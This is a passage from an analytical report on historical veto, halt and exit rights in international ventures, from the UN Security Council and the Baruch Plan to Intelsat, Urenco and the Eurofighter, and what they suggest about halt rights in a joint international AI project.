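Secrecy also made the original bargain easier. Roosevelt could grant the veto with a signature because no legislature had to approve it. When officials discussed a replacement in 1946, the Americans worried about having to register it with the United Nations, which would make it public. To avoid this, the governments put the new terms in the committee's minutes in 1948. A joint AI project would need large sums and data centres that nobody could hide, so an American president would have to defend each halt right in public.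 If the agreement were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would also have to vote for it.

Britain later obtained a narrower right. In January 1952 the British and American governments confirmed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. The United States accepted that an ally could have a say over what happened on its own territory, but not control over the whole American arsenal. A joint AI project could give each host country the power to shut down the data centres on its territory.

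### The great powers' veto in the UN Charter

Vandenberg did not object to a veto that the United States itself held. In 1945 he was one of the American delegates at the San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter. The Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block any non-procedural decision. Forethought notes that the permanent members insisted on this veto and the other states on a supermajority. The original council had 11 members and needed seven votes for a decision, so the permanent members had to win over at least two of the six elected members, and any five elected members could block a decision.

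Both the United States and the Soviet Union made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. The Soviet Union wanted it because it expected to be outnumbered. American negotiators remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and they wanted to be able to promise that the UN could not order American troops into action against the US government's wishes. The Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to two.

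Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much to fear from the other's Security Council veto. The Soviet Union could deny the United States the Council's approval, but it could not ground American bombers or close American laboratories. A halt right in a joint AI project would constrain the leading state far more than the veto did if that state's best engineers and computers were inside the project.

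Many smaller states disliked the arrangement. An Australian amendment to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto failed by 20 votes to ten, with 15 abstentions. The voting rule then passed by 30 votes to two, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, another American delegate, told the opponents that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

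All 50 states at the conference signed. The smaller states could not create a useful security organisation without the great powers, and staying out would not have protected them from a great-power war. This fits Gruber's account of why states join on terms they dislike. The smaller states also gained equal votes in the General Assembly and a promise that members would consider a conference to review the Charter within about ten years. The promise was worth little, because amendments take effect only if all five permanent members agree, and the review conference has never met.

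Cautious states might similarly join an AI project in which only the United States and China could order a halt. But the UN asked less of its smaller members, which did not have to pay for a dangerous technology or give up their own work on it. The two powers' halt rights would also not protect a cautious state if both powers wanted to continue.

Unlike a halt right, the UN Charter's veto cannot stop something already under way. In June 1950, the Security Council called on members to help defend South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. When he returned in August, he could block further resolutions but not cancel that one.

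### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, under which no government could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, demanded "swift, certain and condign punishment" in a letter that Hewlett and Duncan quote. He wanted an international authority to own or manage all atomic work that could contribute to weapons, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect.

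The Baruch Plan is the closest of the nuclear cases to a joint AI project, because the international authority it proposed would have carried out dangerous development itself. But the plan's ban on vetoes was meant to prevent a single state from obstructing the authority, and it gave nobody a right to halt the authority's work.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and agree on controls afterwards. In February 1947 he offered amendments under which an international body would inspect and manage existing plants as soon as a treaty was concluded. But most of the body's operations would be subject to the veto, so a government under suspicion could have stopped them. His June proposals let each country run its own atomic programme and gave inspectors access, but kept a veto.

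The commission approved its first report, which largely followed the American plan, at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect because the report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had good reason to expect that a majority would overrule it. In February 1947 the Security Council voted nine to none to keep atomic energy out of its general disarmament talks, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That September, the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its second report by ten votes to one, with Poland abstaining. With ten members on the other side, the Soviet Union would have been safe only if decisions needed at least 11 votes. In the payoff model, the leader leaves when a hostile bloc can reach the halt threshold by itself. The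 Soviet Union was behind, but it faced the same problem with a much larger bloc.

Even so, the veto was probably not the main reason the plan failed. David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that abolishing the veto would help much. Punishing a great power for building bombs would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rule.

The two sides also disagreed about who should take the first risk. The diplomat George Kennan concluded in August 1947 that the United States could not destroy its bombs without a security guarantee, and that the Soviet Union would accept only immediate destruction, with security to be negotiated later. Changing the voting rule would not have settled this disagreement. Earlier that year, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had seen another obstacle in Soviet leaders' unwillingness to open their territory. Gromyko complained in March that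 the plan would mean intolerable interference in domestic affairs. The disputes over the veto and inspection overlapped, because the Soviet Union wanted the veto to control what inspectors could do.

Kennan also thought that Moscow could prolong the talks while it developed its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. A rival that expects to catch up has less reason to accept control by a majority it cannot join. China might react the same way to a joint AI project dominated by American allies, especially if its own models were improving quickly.

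American commitment to the plan was weaker than the votes suggest, and Washington might have hesitated if Moscow had agreed. In September 1947 the Under Secretary of the Navy for Air, John Sullivan, could not see how the Senate would ratify a treaty based on the commission's work. Forrestal asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union suddenly accepted. Some other delegates resented the way Baruch had pushed the plan through, and Acheson thought that British and French support might soon disappear.

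The Soviet Union refused to join without a veto, and the United States rejected the Soviet terms that included one. This suggests that there may be no voting threshold that both the leader and its rival would accept when neither trusts the other to disarm. It is not proof, because the two governments also never agreed on the order of disarmament or the terms of inspection, and either dispute could have ended the talks on its own.

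### Two keys for one missile

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could reach American cities, and European governments wondered whether the United States would still fight for them. In December 1957 it offered its NATO allies missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from Europe. Britain took 60 Thor missiles, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15.

Both governments had to agree before anyone could fire one of these missiles. For a Thor, a British officer turned one key to launch the missile and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Either government alone could therefore prevent firing, so the host had a unilateral veto over the missiles' use, which it could enforce physically.

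The hosts wanted a say because the missiles would make them targets. The United States risked little by giving them one. American law already required Americans to keep custody of the warheads, and the 105 missiles were a small part of an arsenal of roughly 18,000 warheads in 1960. If Britain had refused to turn its key, the United States could still have used nearly all its other weapons.

The leading power might therefore readily accept a foreign switch that controlled only a small part of its computing power. Such a switch would suit a host that worried about misuse of the machines on its territory. It would do little for a cautious state that feared a worldwide accident, because the leading power could continue the same training run elsewhere.

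The dual-key offer did not persuade every ally. Norway and Denmark refused to have nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime. A say over firing would not have helped them much, because the danger they wanted to avoid was the presence of the weapons. France refused to accept American nuclear weapons that it did not control, and in 1959 the United States moved about 200 aircraft from French bases to Britain and West Germany. All three countries stayed in the alliance. The right of consent seems to have mattered most to governments that would accept missiles but were uneasy about how the United States might use them.

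Their right also covered only firing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, without consulting the Turkish government. Turkey agreed to the removal early in 1963, with American missile submarines in the Mediterranean as a substitute. The Jupiters were gone by April, which left Turkey without a key. A state with a switch in a local data centre could similarly lose its influence if the leader moved the computers, so it would want a say before the leader promised to move them.

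The United States worried that allies might fire American nuclear weapons without permission. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 found that sometimes little more than an American sentry kept allied crews from using American warheads. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe that could be opened only with a code held by the Americans. Large and small powers alike sometimes prefer a physical safeguard to a promise. A chip that needs a licence from several governments would give each of them a similar lock, but on the development of AI rather than its use.

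### The Multilateral Force

The proposed Multilateral Force would have gone beyond dual keys by making allies joint owners of a nuclear fleet. The United States first suggested the force in December 1960, when the missiles were to go on submarines. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships with crews from several countries, carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Washington hoped above all to give West Germany a respectable share in nuclear defence, so that it would not want its own bomb.

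The participants never agreed on a rule for firing. American consent would have been necessary, and the other main participants would probably have had vetoes too. If eight governments each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to fire, independently of the others, all eight would agree only 43 per cent of the time. That might suit a government that feared being dragged into war, but many Europeans feared that the United States would fail to defend them, and extra vetoes made that fear worse.

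Members of a joint AI project could have equally different reasons for joining. A cautious state may want to be able to stop the work, while a state that mainly wants the technology may fear that others will stop it. Requiring everyone's consent would attract the first kind of member and might put off the second, even if both were small allies of the leader.

The American veto also created a problem that no one solved. The allies would pay for missiles that they could not fire without Washington's consent, and French critics could dismiss the fleet as an American force with European money. But removing the veto would have given other countries control of nuclear weapons, which Congress was unlikely to allow. The Soviet Union and some of West Germany's allies also feared any arrangement that might bring the Germans closer to a bomb. Some American officials suggested that a united Europe might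 one day run the force without an American veto, which further alarmed those who feared German influence.

The veto was only one of the plan's problems. France opposed it, and Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons, was lukewarm. Britain's new government, which took office in October 1964, proposed a different force based largely on existing British and American weapons. Military officers doubted that NATO needed the ships. West Germany was the only strong supporter among the larger allies, and a mainly American and German fleet would have caused the alarm the plan was meant to prevent. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the proposal faded during 1965.

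NATO then set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy but have no veto over the American arsenal. West Germany joined the group and in 1969 signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had wanted a larger role, but it depended on American troops for its defence and had no good alternative. An ally in that position might accept information and consultation in place of a halt right over AI. A cautious state that did not depend on the United States for its security could more easily stay out of a joint project.

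## Jointly owned technology: satellites, uranium enrichment, seabed mining and fighter aircraft

When governments jointly own a technology that they mean to sell or use in peacetime, they vote on budgets, contracts and exports, so a refusal can hold up the work. Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement did not give it that power. Nobody expected satellites, seabed mining, centrifuges or fighter aircraft to cause a worldwide disaster, so these ventures are better evidence of the terms a leading power will accept than of how a state decides when it fears such a disaster.

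### Satellites: a block that could expire after 60 days

Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as the model for his AI project, began in 1964 as a joint venture to own and run communications satellites for the whole world. Members shared the costs and voted in proportion to their shares, which negotiators based on expected use. The United States held 61 per cent of the votes through the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had created. Western Europe held 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, according to the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966).

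Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. The annex figure of 61 per cent fits the rest of the treaty better. Later members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, which would have reduced a 61 per cent share to 50.6 per cent, but a 60.1 per cent share to just under half.

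The United States had a permanent majority and could settle ordinary business alone. On 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by 12.5 points. For some of these matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days.

| Decision | Votes needed in favour | Votes needed to block, out of the allies' 39 | Could Western Europe block it alone? |
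|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority | Impossible | No |
| The 14 listed matters | 73.5 | More than 26.5 | Yes |
| First satellites, after 60 days | 69.5 | More than 30.5 | No |

Western Europe had enough votes to block a decision, but only if almost all of its states voted together. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, it needed only four more points. Britain, France or West Germany alone could supply them, as could Italy and Switzerland together.

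After 60 days, Washington needed 8.5 points from other countries, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on including these three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. As long as all three supported Washington, Europe could delay the first satellites for two months but not stop them. If Japan alone had sided with Europe, the block would have continued past the 60 days.

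The lower margin applied only to the early satellites that were meant to provide basic global coverage by late 1967. Europe could permanently block decisions on later generations of satellites and on the other listed matters, such as charges and entry terms.

A joint AI project could copy this by making a halt easy to order but hard to extend. For example, four of ten members could stop a training run for 60 days, but a longer halt would require the agreement of seven. Under Gan's main assumptions, a 60-day halt would reduce the leading power's lead over an outside rival by about 30 per cent. That is a substantial loss, but the leading power would know the limit before it signed.

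Other parts of the Intelsat treaty made the allies' position weaker than it appears in the table. The treaty obliged members to honour contracts that Comsat had signed before the treaty opened for signature. Comsat had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, so the allies had no vote on whether to build it. A leading AI power could ask for the same exemption for training runs it had begun before the project started, and those might be the runs that worried cautious states most.

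New members could also dilute the allies' votes. If newcomers had taken their full 17 per cent, Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have held about 32 per cent. The United States could then have got the 12.5 points it needed from the newcomers and passed a listed decision even if all its original partners opposed it. A cautious state negotiating a blocking minority would be wise to check whether new members could dilute that minority.

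Leaving would not have stopped the work either. A member could withdraw with three months' notice, but it still owed its share of existing contracts, and the others would divide its votes among themselves. A member that disliked an expansion could stay but refuse to pay towards costs above the first 200 million dollars, and its share would shrink accordingly.

### Why both sides signed in 1964

The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite system without partners. It chose to include them because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that served poor countries as well as rich ones, according to Forethought. It also needed other governments to accept ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies. By sharing votes in Intelsat, it gave up less than it seemed to, because its allies could have obstructed a global system even without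 those votes.

The United States wanted to use its lead quickly. A position paper from early 1964, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, described American bargaining power as possibly "at its peak" in the satellite system's first years. It predicted that European governments would demand assurances about the permanent arrangements in return for letting Comsat manage the system at first. The interim treaty gave them such assurances by requiring a new conference within a few years.

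Western European governments had little choice about the early years. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they were years away from being able to launch a communications satellite. Their best asset was unity, and they refused American requests for separate talks with each country. Weighted voting also suited them better than it suited most of the world. Britain's model was the International Monetary Fund, where rich countries have most of the votes (Slotten, 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

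Comsat itself nearly backed out of the agreement in June 1964. Some of its directors wanted to postpone it after the negotiators had initialled it, and they gave way only when the chairman threatened to resign, according to *Interview with Richard Colino* (Seavey, 1985). Colino worked on the negotiations as an American official and later joined Comsat, but he was not in the room, and the directors' main worry may have been that shareholders had not yet elected a permanent board. Even so, Washington's consent to a joint AI project might not be enough, because American companies own most of the frontier AI work that the project would take over.

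The Soviet Union, the leading power's rival, stayed out. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended delaying talks with Moscow until June 1964, when he expected the European negotiations to be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* reports that American negotiators then explained to Soviet officials why the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. Moscow also had little need for an international system, so the voting rule alone does not explain its decision. But Washington settled its terms with its allies before it dealt with its rival, and an American government designing a joint AI project might well do the same.

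### How the United States gave up its own veto

Members negotiated the permanent agreement from 1969 to 1971, and it took effect in 1973. It capped any member at 40 per cent of the votes. Under the text published by the United Nations (1981), an important decision needed the approval of either at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, whatever their share of the votes.

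To block a decision, opponents therefore needed more than a third of the votes and at least four board members. The United States could no longer block a decision alone, but it could with any three other members. The other members could also block the United States more easily. They had needed about 68 per cent of the non-American votes to do so on the listed matters in 1964, but needed about 56 per cent with the United States at the 40 per cent cap.

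This double requirement might suit a joint AI project. If a halt required four members with a third of the votes between them, neither one large rival nor a group of very small states could order it. But to order a halt, a cautious state would need at least one partner with a large share, and such partners would have paid the most to keep the work going.

In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation in the final negotiations, explained the concession. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and most wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. Comsat's managers expected American use of the satellites to grow more slowly than other countries' use, which would have reduced Comsat's share of the votes anyway. Comsat also kept a contract to manage the system for six more years. Even so, its chairman,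 James McCormack, seemed to Washburn to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

A leading power may be more willing to give up a veto if it expects to lose it anyway, much as Ikenberry's account of post-war settlements would predict. Forethought adds that interim agreements appeal to a leading power that cares most about early decisions.

The United States also had control that did not depend on votes, because nobody else in the West could launch a large communications satellite. It could therefore refuse to launch a system that competed with Intelsat. In the memorandum *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), the director of the Office of Telecommunications Management, part of the president's executive office, called launch services the one area in which the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. He also warned that an assembly in which votes did not depend on use might harm the largest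 users, especially the United States.

Europe did not have its own working launcher until 1979, which probably made it easier for the United States to concede votes in 1971. The United States therefore gave away less power than the 40 per cent cap suggests. Control over advanced chips might similarly make it easier to concede votes in an AI project.

The United States also compromised on competing systems. It had wanted a single global network, but it agreed that members could set up regional ones after consulting Intelsat. Intelsat's members could advise against such a system but not forbid it, and they disagreed about what counted as a negative verdict. According to a State Department letter, the American delegation and several others thought a proposal failed if it did not win two-thirds of the votes. Under the opposing interpretation, it failed only if two-thirds voted against it, so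 a project supported by half the members would not be rejected.

These rules seldom had to settle an open dispute in the early years, because members made most decisions unanimously. They may have compromised in advance because they knew who could block what, or they may have wanted the same satellites. The partners stayed together and the membership kept growing, which suggests that a blocking right need not deter a leader from taking part if it has a time limit and the leader's allies hold the deciding votes.

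### Seabed mining: when approval is the default

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it was also meant to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private miners could be forced to sell the Enterprise their technology. President Reagan refused to sign the convention. He objected to the technology transfers, the limits on production, and the voting rules, which he thought would give the United States too little influence over decisions. A future conference could also have amended the mining rules and bound the United States to the changes without its consent.

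Most other industrial countries stayed out as well, and governments renegotiated the terms in 1994. The new agreement reserved a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. It also divided the Council into four chambers. Three have four seats each, for the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the largest exporters. The developing countries among the remaining members form the fourth.

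Most of the Council's important decisions now need two-thirds of the votes, and they fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want. The United States would need two allies in its chamber to block a decision, a position similar to the one it had accepted at Intelsat. It would also have a seat on the Finance Committee, which decides by consensus and must recommend any financial decision before the Council can take it.

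Mining plans follow a different rule. A plan recommended by the Authority's technical commission passes unless two-thirds of the Council votes to reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If all 36 members vote, rejection takes at least 24 votes, including at least three in each four-member chamber. Any two large consumers can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to stop. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days.

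This rule resembled one in the 1982 text, which already let a recommended plan pass unless the Council rejected it by consensus. The 1994 agreement mainly offered the United States more influence over the Authority's other decisions and an end to compulsory technology transfers and production limits.

A joint AI project with the same default would continue a training run unless most members, including most of the largest funders, voted to stop it. That would reassure a leader who feared obstruction, but a cautious state could stop a run only with broad support from other members.

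The new terms changed who joined. Germany, Italy, France, Japan, China, Britain and Russia became parties between 1994 and 1997. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement for the United States and sent it to the Senate with the Convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved them in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on them in the three decades after Clinton signed.

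The American government accepted the Authority's chambers as an adequate substitute for weighted voting. The opposition came from senators, many of whom disliked paying royalties to an international body or giving it any authority over American companies. Forethought's suggestion that the Authority lost the United States because its members would not accept weighted voting is therefore doubtful. A voting rule that satisfies a president's negotiators may still fail in the Senate.

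The Authority also has a rule that works almost like a unilateral halt right. The Council can adopt regulations for commercial mining only by consensus, so a single member can block them with a formal objection. By mid-2025, more than 35 governments had called for a ban, a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, including France, Germany, Canada, Britain, Chile and Palau.

The 1994 agreement limits this power too. A state whose companies want to mine can ask the Authority to finish the regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, its Council must still consider applications. Nauru made such a request in June 2021, the deadline passed in July 2023, and the Council still had no mining regulations two years later.

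The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that Nauru had sponsored, then turned to the United States. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 US law, including licences for areas beyond national waters. The company applied within days. In January 2026, the US ocean agency issued a rule that let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. Many members of the Authority objected that no state may license such mining alone, but the United States had never accepted the Convention's rules.

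This is a discouraging precedent for cautious states. They could delay only the mining that went through the Authority, while the United States, the largest economy, offered companies another route. The delay also gave at least one company a reason to take that route. However, the law behind the American licences is older than the Convention, so the blocking rule cannot explain why the United States originally stayed out. If the leading power stayed out of a joint AI project, a halt right in that project would likewise not stop companies from working under that power's laws, and AI companies could move more easily than a mining company.

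### Uranium enrichment: three governments with a veto each

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to enrich uranium together in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Their company, Urenco, runs the business, and a committee of the three governments supervises it. The committee must agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as safeguards and technology transfer, so each government has a veto over them. In this respect Urenco is closer to a project with unilateral rights than Intelsat was, although none of the three countries was a dominant power that could easily have gone ahead without the others.

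The Netherlands tested the arrangement in the late 1970s. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, and Urenco was to enrich uranium for them. Brazil had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members of the Dutch parliament feared that it might extract plutonium from the used fuel and build a bomb. They wanted firm international control over the plutonium first, while Britain and West Germany were ready to supply Brazil on easier terms. Tens of thousands demonstrated in Almelo in March 1978. The Dutch government consented later that year, after pressing for stronger safeguards.

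The smallest partner could delay a valuable contract and bargain over its conditions, but it did not stop the sale. The dispute's effect on the partnership is less clear. West Germany later opened an enrichment plant at Gronau, which made it less dependent on the Dutch plant at Almelo. But West Germany had many reactors, so it had good reason to want enrichment at home anyway. Gronau also belonged to Urenco, so the other two governments kept their say over it.

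All three governments stayed, and France joined part of the business despite the vetoes. In 2005 it signed a treaty with the three that let its state-owned nuclear company buy half of Urenco's centrifuge-making subsidiary, under the supervision of all four governments. France already had an enrichment industry, but its plant used an older method that consumed far more electricity. A strong state may accept its partners' vetoes when those partners own technology it would take years to develop. The United States has less reason to do so in AI, because most of the best models are American.

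The United States allowed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico, which has produced enriched uranium since 2010, but it did not become a partner or gain access to the centrifuge designs. A state that wants only the output of a joint AI project might likewise host a data centre or buy access to models, and leave the halt rights to others.

Requiring unanimity also failed to stop the technology from spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in that country's bomb programme. A veto over official transfers did not protect the partners against theft, which is one of the risks a leading AI power would consider before sharing its work.

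### Fighter aircraft: what partners did after a long refusal

Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain began developing the Eurofighter together in the 1980s. France took part in the early talks, but it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could fly from carriers. It had a good alternative in building its own fighter, so when its partners would not accept its terms, it left in 1985 and built the Rafale alone.

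The remaining partners soon found that one member could disrupt development even without a formal right to halt it. In 1992, with the Cold War over and reunification straining its budget, Germany threatened to pull out before production. Its partners had planned to share the costs four ways, so they agreed to a cheaper version of the aircraft, and Germany stayed.

Export sales gave each partner more lasting leverage. Every Eurofighter contains parts from all four countries, and each government licenses the export of its own parts. Germany makes the main centre section of the fuselage, so it can withhold a licence and physically prevent a sale that Britain has negotiated. The equivalent in an AI project would be a veto over deployment, backed by control of an essential component.

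Germany used this power against Saudi Arabia, which had bought 72 of the aircraft from Britain in 2007 and signed a preliminary agreement for 48 more in March 2018. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom. In February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked his German counterpart to exempt large joint projects. Germany kept blocking the sale until January 2024, when it said it would no longer oppose it, citing Saudi Arabia's help in defending Israel against missiles. Saudi Arabia had meanwhile shown interest in the Rafale.

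Germany is not part of Britain's next fighter project, but its long veto on exports to Saudi Arabia cannot explain why. Germany announced a new fighter with France in July 2017, and Britain launched its own programme, Tempest, in July 2018. The veto followed Khashoggi's murder, which came after both decisions. Germany's caution about exports was already well known, however, and may have counted against it.

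The refusal more clearly affected the terms of cooperation. In October 2019, France and Germany agreed that neither would oppose the other's exports from joint projects unless its direct interests or national security were at stake. They also agreed to waive most objections where one country's parts made up less than 20 per cent of a weapon's value. Germany stayed in the project with France but accepted a narrower right to block exports.

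Britain, Italy and Japan combined their fighter aircraft plans in December 2022 and signed a treaty a year later to run the programme. Under the treaty, each partner is expected to support the others' exports as far as its own laws allow. This discourages casual objections, but a determined government can still refuse by applying or changing its laws.

Japan was a surprising choice for anyone who wanted to avoid vetoes, because when it joined, its rules barred it from exporting a jointly developed fighter to other countries. On paper, that made it a more restrictive partner than Germany. Britain and Italy accepted it anyway because it brought money, advanced industry and a large order. They then pressed it to relax its rules. In March 2024, the Japanese cabinet agreed to allow exports of the new fighter to countries that had a defence equipment agreement with Japan and were not at war, with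 a separate cabinet decision for each sale.

Partners can thus accept a member with a strong power to refuse if they need its contribution and expect they can soften its position. A blocked sale still leaves a partner with aircraft for its own air force, so partners may be more reluctant to accept a power that could stop the work itself.

The right to refuse can also cover the admission of new members. Saudi Arabia asked in 2023 to join the fighter programme as a full partner. Britain and Italy were reportedly open to the idea, but Japan resisted, partly because another partner could complicate the schedule and export rules.

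## What statistical studies and experiments show about exits, vetoes and joining

The nuclear and commercial ventures were few, and each had its own reasons for succeeding or failing. Political scientists have compared hundreds of treaties and organisations to find wider patterns, and economists have run laboratory experiments in which people decide whether to join. Most of this research concerns rights weaker than a halt right, such as the right to leave, to refuse consent or to suspend an obligation.

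### Escapes from trade rules

Antidumping is the main right that lets governments temporarily escape an obligation in world trade. A government that finds a foreign company selling a product below its normal price can put an extra duty on that product, even if it has promised low tariffs. To use this right, a country needs a domestic law for investigating complaints, and not every country has one.

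Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with such a law were significantly more likely to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the idea that a protective right makes states more willing to join and lets them promise more.

Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping laws would have been misleading, because a government that plans to join the WTO has reason to pass such a law in preparation. Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining does make states more likely to adopt one, so they model both decisions. Corrections of this kind usually depend on a factor that affects whether a country has the law but has no other influence on whether it joins, and few factors meet that condition beyond doubt.

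States don't always want as much freedom as they could get. Some WTO members could more than double their trade protection overnight without breaking their commitments, while others have very little room. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) argues that members differ because states have to give something up both to obtain flexibility and to use it. A cautious state that asked for a unilateral halt right would probably have to give up something else, such as part of its share of the chips, and might settle for a weaker right.

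An escape clause also has to work when a state needs it. WTO judges overturned many of the emergency tariffs that governments had imposed under the treaty's general escape clause. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, a commentary, argues that weaker escape clauses have made it harder to keep the major trading countries cooperating. The United States later vetoed the appointment of new appeal judges, which it could do alone because appointments needed consensus. This shut down much of the system for settling disputes. A leading power may therefore find a unilateral halt right useful even if it fears other states having one.

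### Which organisations let one member block

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations, about 80 per cent of those founded between 1944 and 2005. They sorted the rules into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting, then estimated how an organisation's purpose and founders affected the choice of rule.

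| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| Manages trade in a commodity | Weighted voting | 30 |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 |
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Does other economic work | Unanimity | 36 |

The estimated chance of a unanimity rule also falls with size, from about 50 per cent with five founding members to about 25 per cent with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. This is consistent with the payoff model, in which the leader accepts a unilateral right only in a small group, but governments may simply have wanted to avoid deadlock in large groups.

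A joint AI project would be like a bank because it would need large sums from a few rich members, and like a security organisation because it would bear on national survival. The estimates for these two features suggest different rules. The United States would expect votes in proportion to its money if it saw the project mainly as an investment, but if it saw the project as a matter of defence, it might want a veto and find it hard to deny one to the other members.

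In one of Blake and Payton's examples, the voting rule determined whether a state joined. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined aluminium ore. It wanted unanimity so that the developing countries could not outvote it, and they agreed so that it would join. A state with a valuable contribution thus protected itself by giving every member a veto. But the veto applied only to joint decisions, so Australia's own mines could keep working whatever the others refused. Australia might have chosen differently if any member could have closed its mines.

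NATO also decides by consensus, and something similar happened there over Libya in 2011. Turkey blocked the alliance's planning because it wanted to restrain France, but France, Britain and the United States had already begun bombing as a separate coalition. Turkey's veto could therefore delay NATO but not stop the bombing.

The main weakness of these data for studying halt thresholds is their broad categories. One category covers every kind of majority rule with equal votes, so the data do not distinguish an organisation in which two members out of ten can block a decision from one in which blocking takes five. In the payoff model, membership changes most in that range. Blake and Payton also record the rule for ordinary business, but a halt would be an exceptional decision that might well have its own rule.

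### Leaving as a substitute for blocking

Weak states that cannot get a veto may accept the right to leave instead. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) examines the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005 and finds that the two rights act as substitutes. Withdrawal clauses appear in the treaties of 41 per cent of organisations that decide by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those with weighted voting.

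In an earlier version of the study, which covered 264 organisations, the odds of having an exit clause were about 2.4 times as high for organisations that did not require unanimity as for those that did. The ratio rose to about four after controlling for the organisation's subject, its size and the inequality of its founders. Missing data cut that comparison to 171 organisations, so the higher ratio may partly reflect a different sample. Daßler and colleagues do not claim that the voting rule caused the exit clause, because governments negotiate both at once.

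Their theory also explains why a powerful state would usually rather grant an exit right than a veto. Suppose the powerful members can change an organisation's policies at a weak member's expense. A veto lets the weak member keep everything it gained by joining. An exit right only stops the others from making membership worse than leaving, so they can still take some of its gains. A weak state that writes the terms therefore asks for a veto. Powerful states that write them offer an exit right, and offer a veto only when the weak member gains so little from belonging that it would be likely to use an exit right.

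The founding of the International Monetary Fund fits this account. Western governments wanted votes weighted in their favour, and smaller countries feared what the Fund might later do with those votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that a State Department adviser thought the freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger countries. Poland, Cuba and Indonesia later withdrew from the Fund.

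Eastern European countries that joined the European Union also demanded an exit right, because the Union had given up most national vetoes. Britain, one of the largest members, later used it. In a joint AI project, too, a right meant to reassure small states may be most useful to a strong one.

In this theory, the weak state loses only what the organisation takes from it, so leaving ends the harm. The finding that states accept exits in place of vetoes probably does not extend to a state that mainly fears an accident, because an accident could harm it even after it left.

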